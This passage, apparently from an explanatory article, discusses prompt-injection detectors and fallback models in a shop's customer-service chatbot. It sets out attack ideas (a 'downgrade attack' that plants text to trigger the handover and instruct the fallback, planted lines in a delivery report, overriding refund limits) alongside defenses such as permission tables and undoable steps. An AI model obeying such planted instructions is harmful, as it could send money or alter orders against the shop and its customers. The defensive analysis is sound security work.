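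A detector that gives only a short verdict is also harder to slow down. One of the detectors in the study had learned to stop after a brief analysis, and the researchers had to force it to keep writing before the attack had much effect. An outsider who can only plant text usually can't force this. But short verdicts leave less room to weigh the context, which was the reason for using a reasoning model.

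### Permissions that survive the switch

A fallback model that keeps the main model's tools, as in Anthropic's built-in handover, is more dangerous if an attacker can trigger the handover.

An attacker who expects the fallback model to be easier to fool can force the chat onto it by planting a passage that sets off the detector and also contains an instruction for whichever model reads it next. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack, after earlier attacks that forced two computers to use weaker encryption. It isn't clear how well this would work on today's pairs of models, because the evidence is mixed on whether the older model in a pair is easier to trick.

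The obvious countermeasure is to withdraw permissions at the moment of the switch. A shop might use rules like these:

| Action | Normal dialogue | Fallback dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Look up this customer's order | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send a refund | Allowed | Staff must approve |
| Change the delivery address | Allowed | Blocked |
| Cancel an order | Allowed | Blocked |

The shop's own software has to enforce these rules, because an attacker can try to override an instruction telling the fallback model not to send refunds. The rules also have to cover background tasks, because one the chatbot started before the switch could still send money after it.

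Customers whom the detector flagged by mistake have to wait for a person to approve their refunds. If 150 of them reach the fallback each hour, a fifth of them want refunds, and each approval takes two minutes, the shop needs one person doing nothing but approvals. An attacker can also lengthen the queue for those approvals.

An easier alternative is to apply a fixed check in both normal and fallback dialogue that allows refunds only to the card used for the purchase. Similar checks did well in TACT-Bench. No one seems to have published a test of withdrawing permissions when a chatbot switches between the two kinds of dialogue.

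### Tasks left half done

A detector can fire while the chatbot is in the middle of a job. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a jacket for a larger size:

```
1. Cancel the original order          done
2. Reserve the larger jacket          detector fires
3. Move the payment to the new order  not started
```

He has now paid for an order that no longer exists. If the fallback sends canned replies, it can't finish the exchange. A fallback model might finish it, or it might start over and try to cancel the order the main model already cancelled.

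Failures can be harder to notice when a job involves several models. A chatbot may use a second model to read a delivery report while it continues the conversation. According to Anthropic's guide, a fallback set up for the main request doesn't cover model calls that start inside a tool. An attacker could therefore plant a line in the report that stops the second model, while the first continues without the report. Developers have to give each of those calls its own fallback. According to the guide, they should also count refusals and fallback answers separately and set an alert for the difference, which shows how many requests got no answer.

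To protect the customer, the shop's software can record each step and how to undo it. When the detector fires at step 2, the software restores the original order. It can also give each refund a unique number, so the payment system ignores a second attempt to send it. Both methods are common in business software, but there seem to be no published tests of either in a chatbot that switches to a fallback.

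Undoing steps takes extra programming, and some steps can't be undone. The shop can't recall an email, and getting a parcel back is slow. A dishonest customer might set off the detector on purpose after the new jacket has left the warehouse, hoping to get his payment back. The software should check what has already shipped before it reverses anything.

For routine jobs, the shop can avoid most of this by having ordinary software make the changes instead of the model. The chatbot collects the order number and the new size, the customer confirms, and the software then makes all three changes together or none of them. Nothing has changed if the detector fires before the customer confirms, and the exchange still goes through if it fires afterward. This only works for jobs the shop can plan in advance, so an unusual request, such as splitting one order between two addresses, would still need the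 model or a member of staff.
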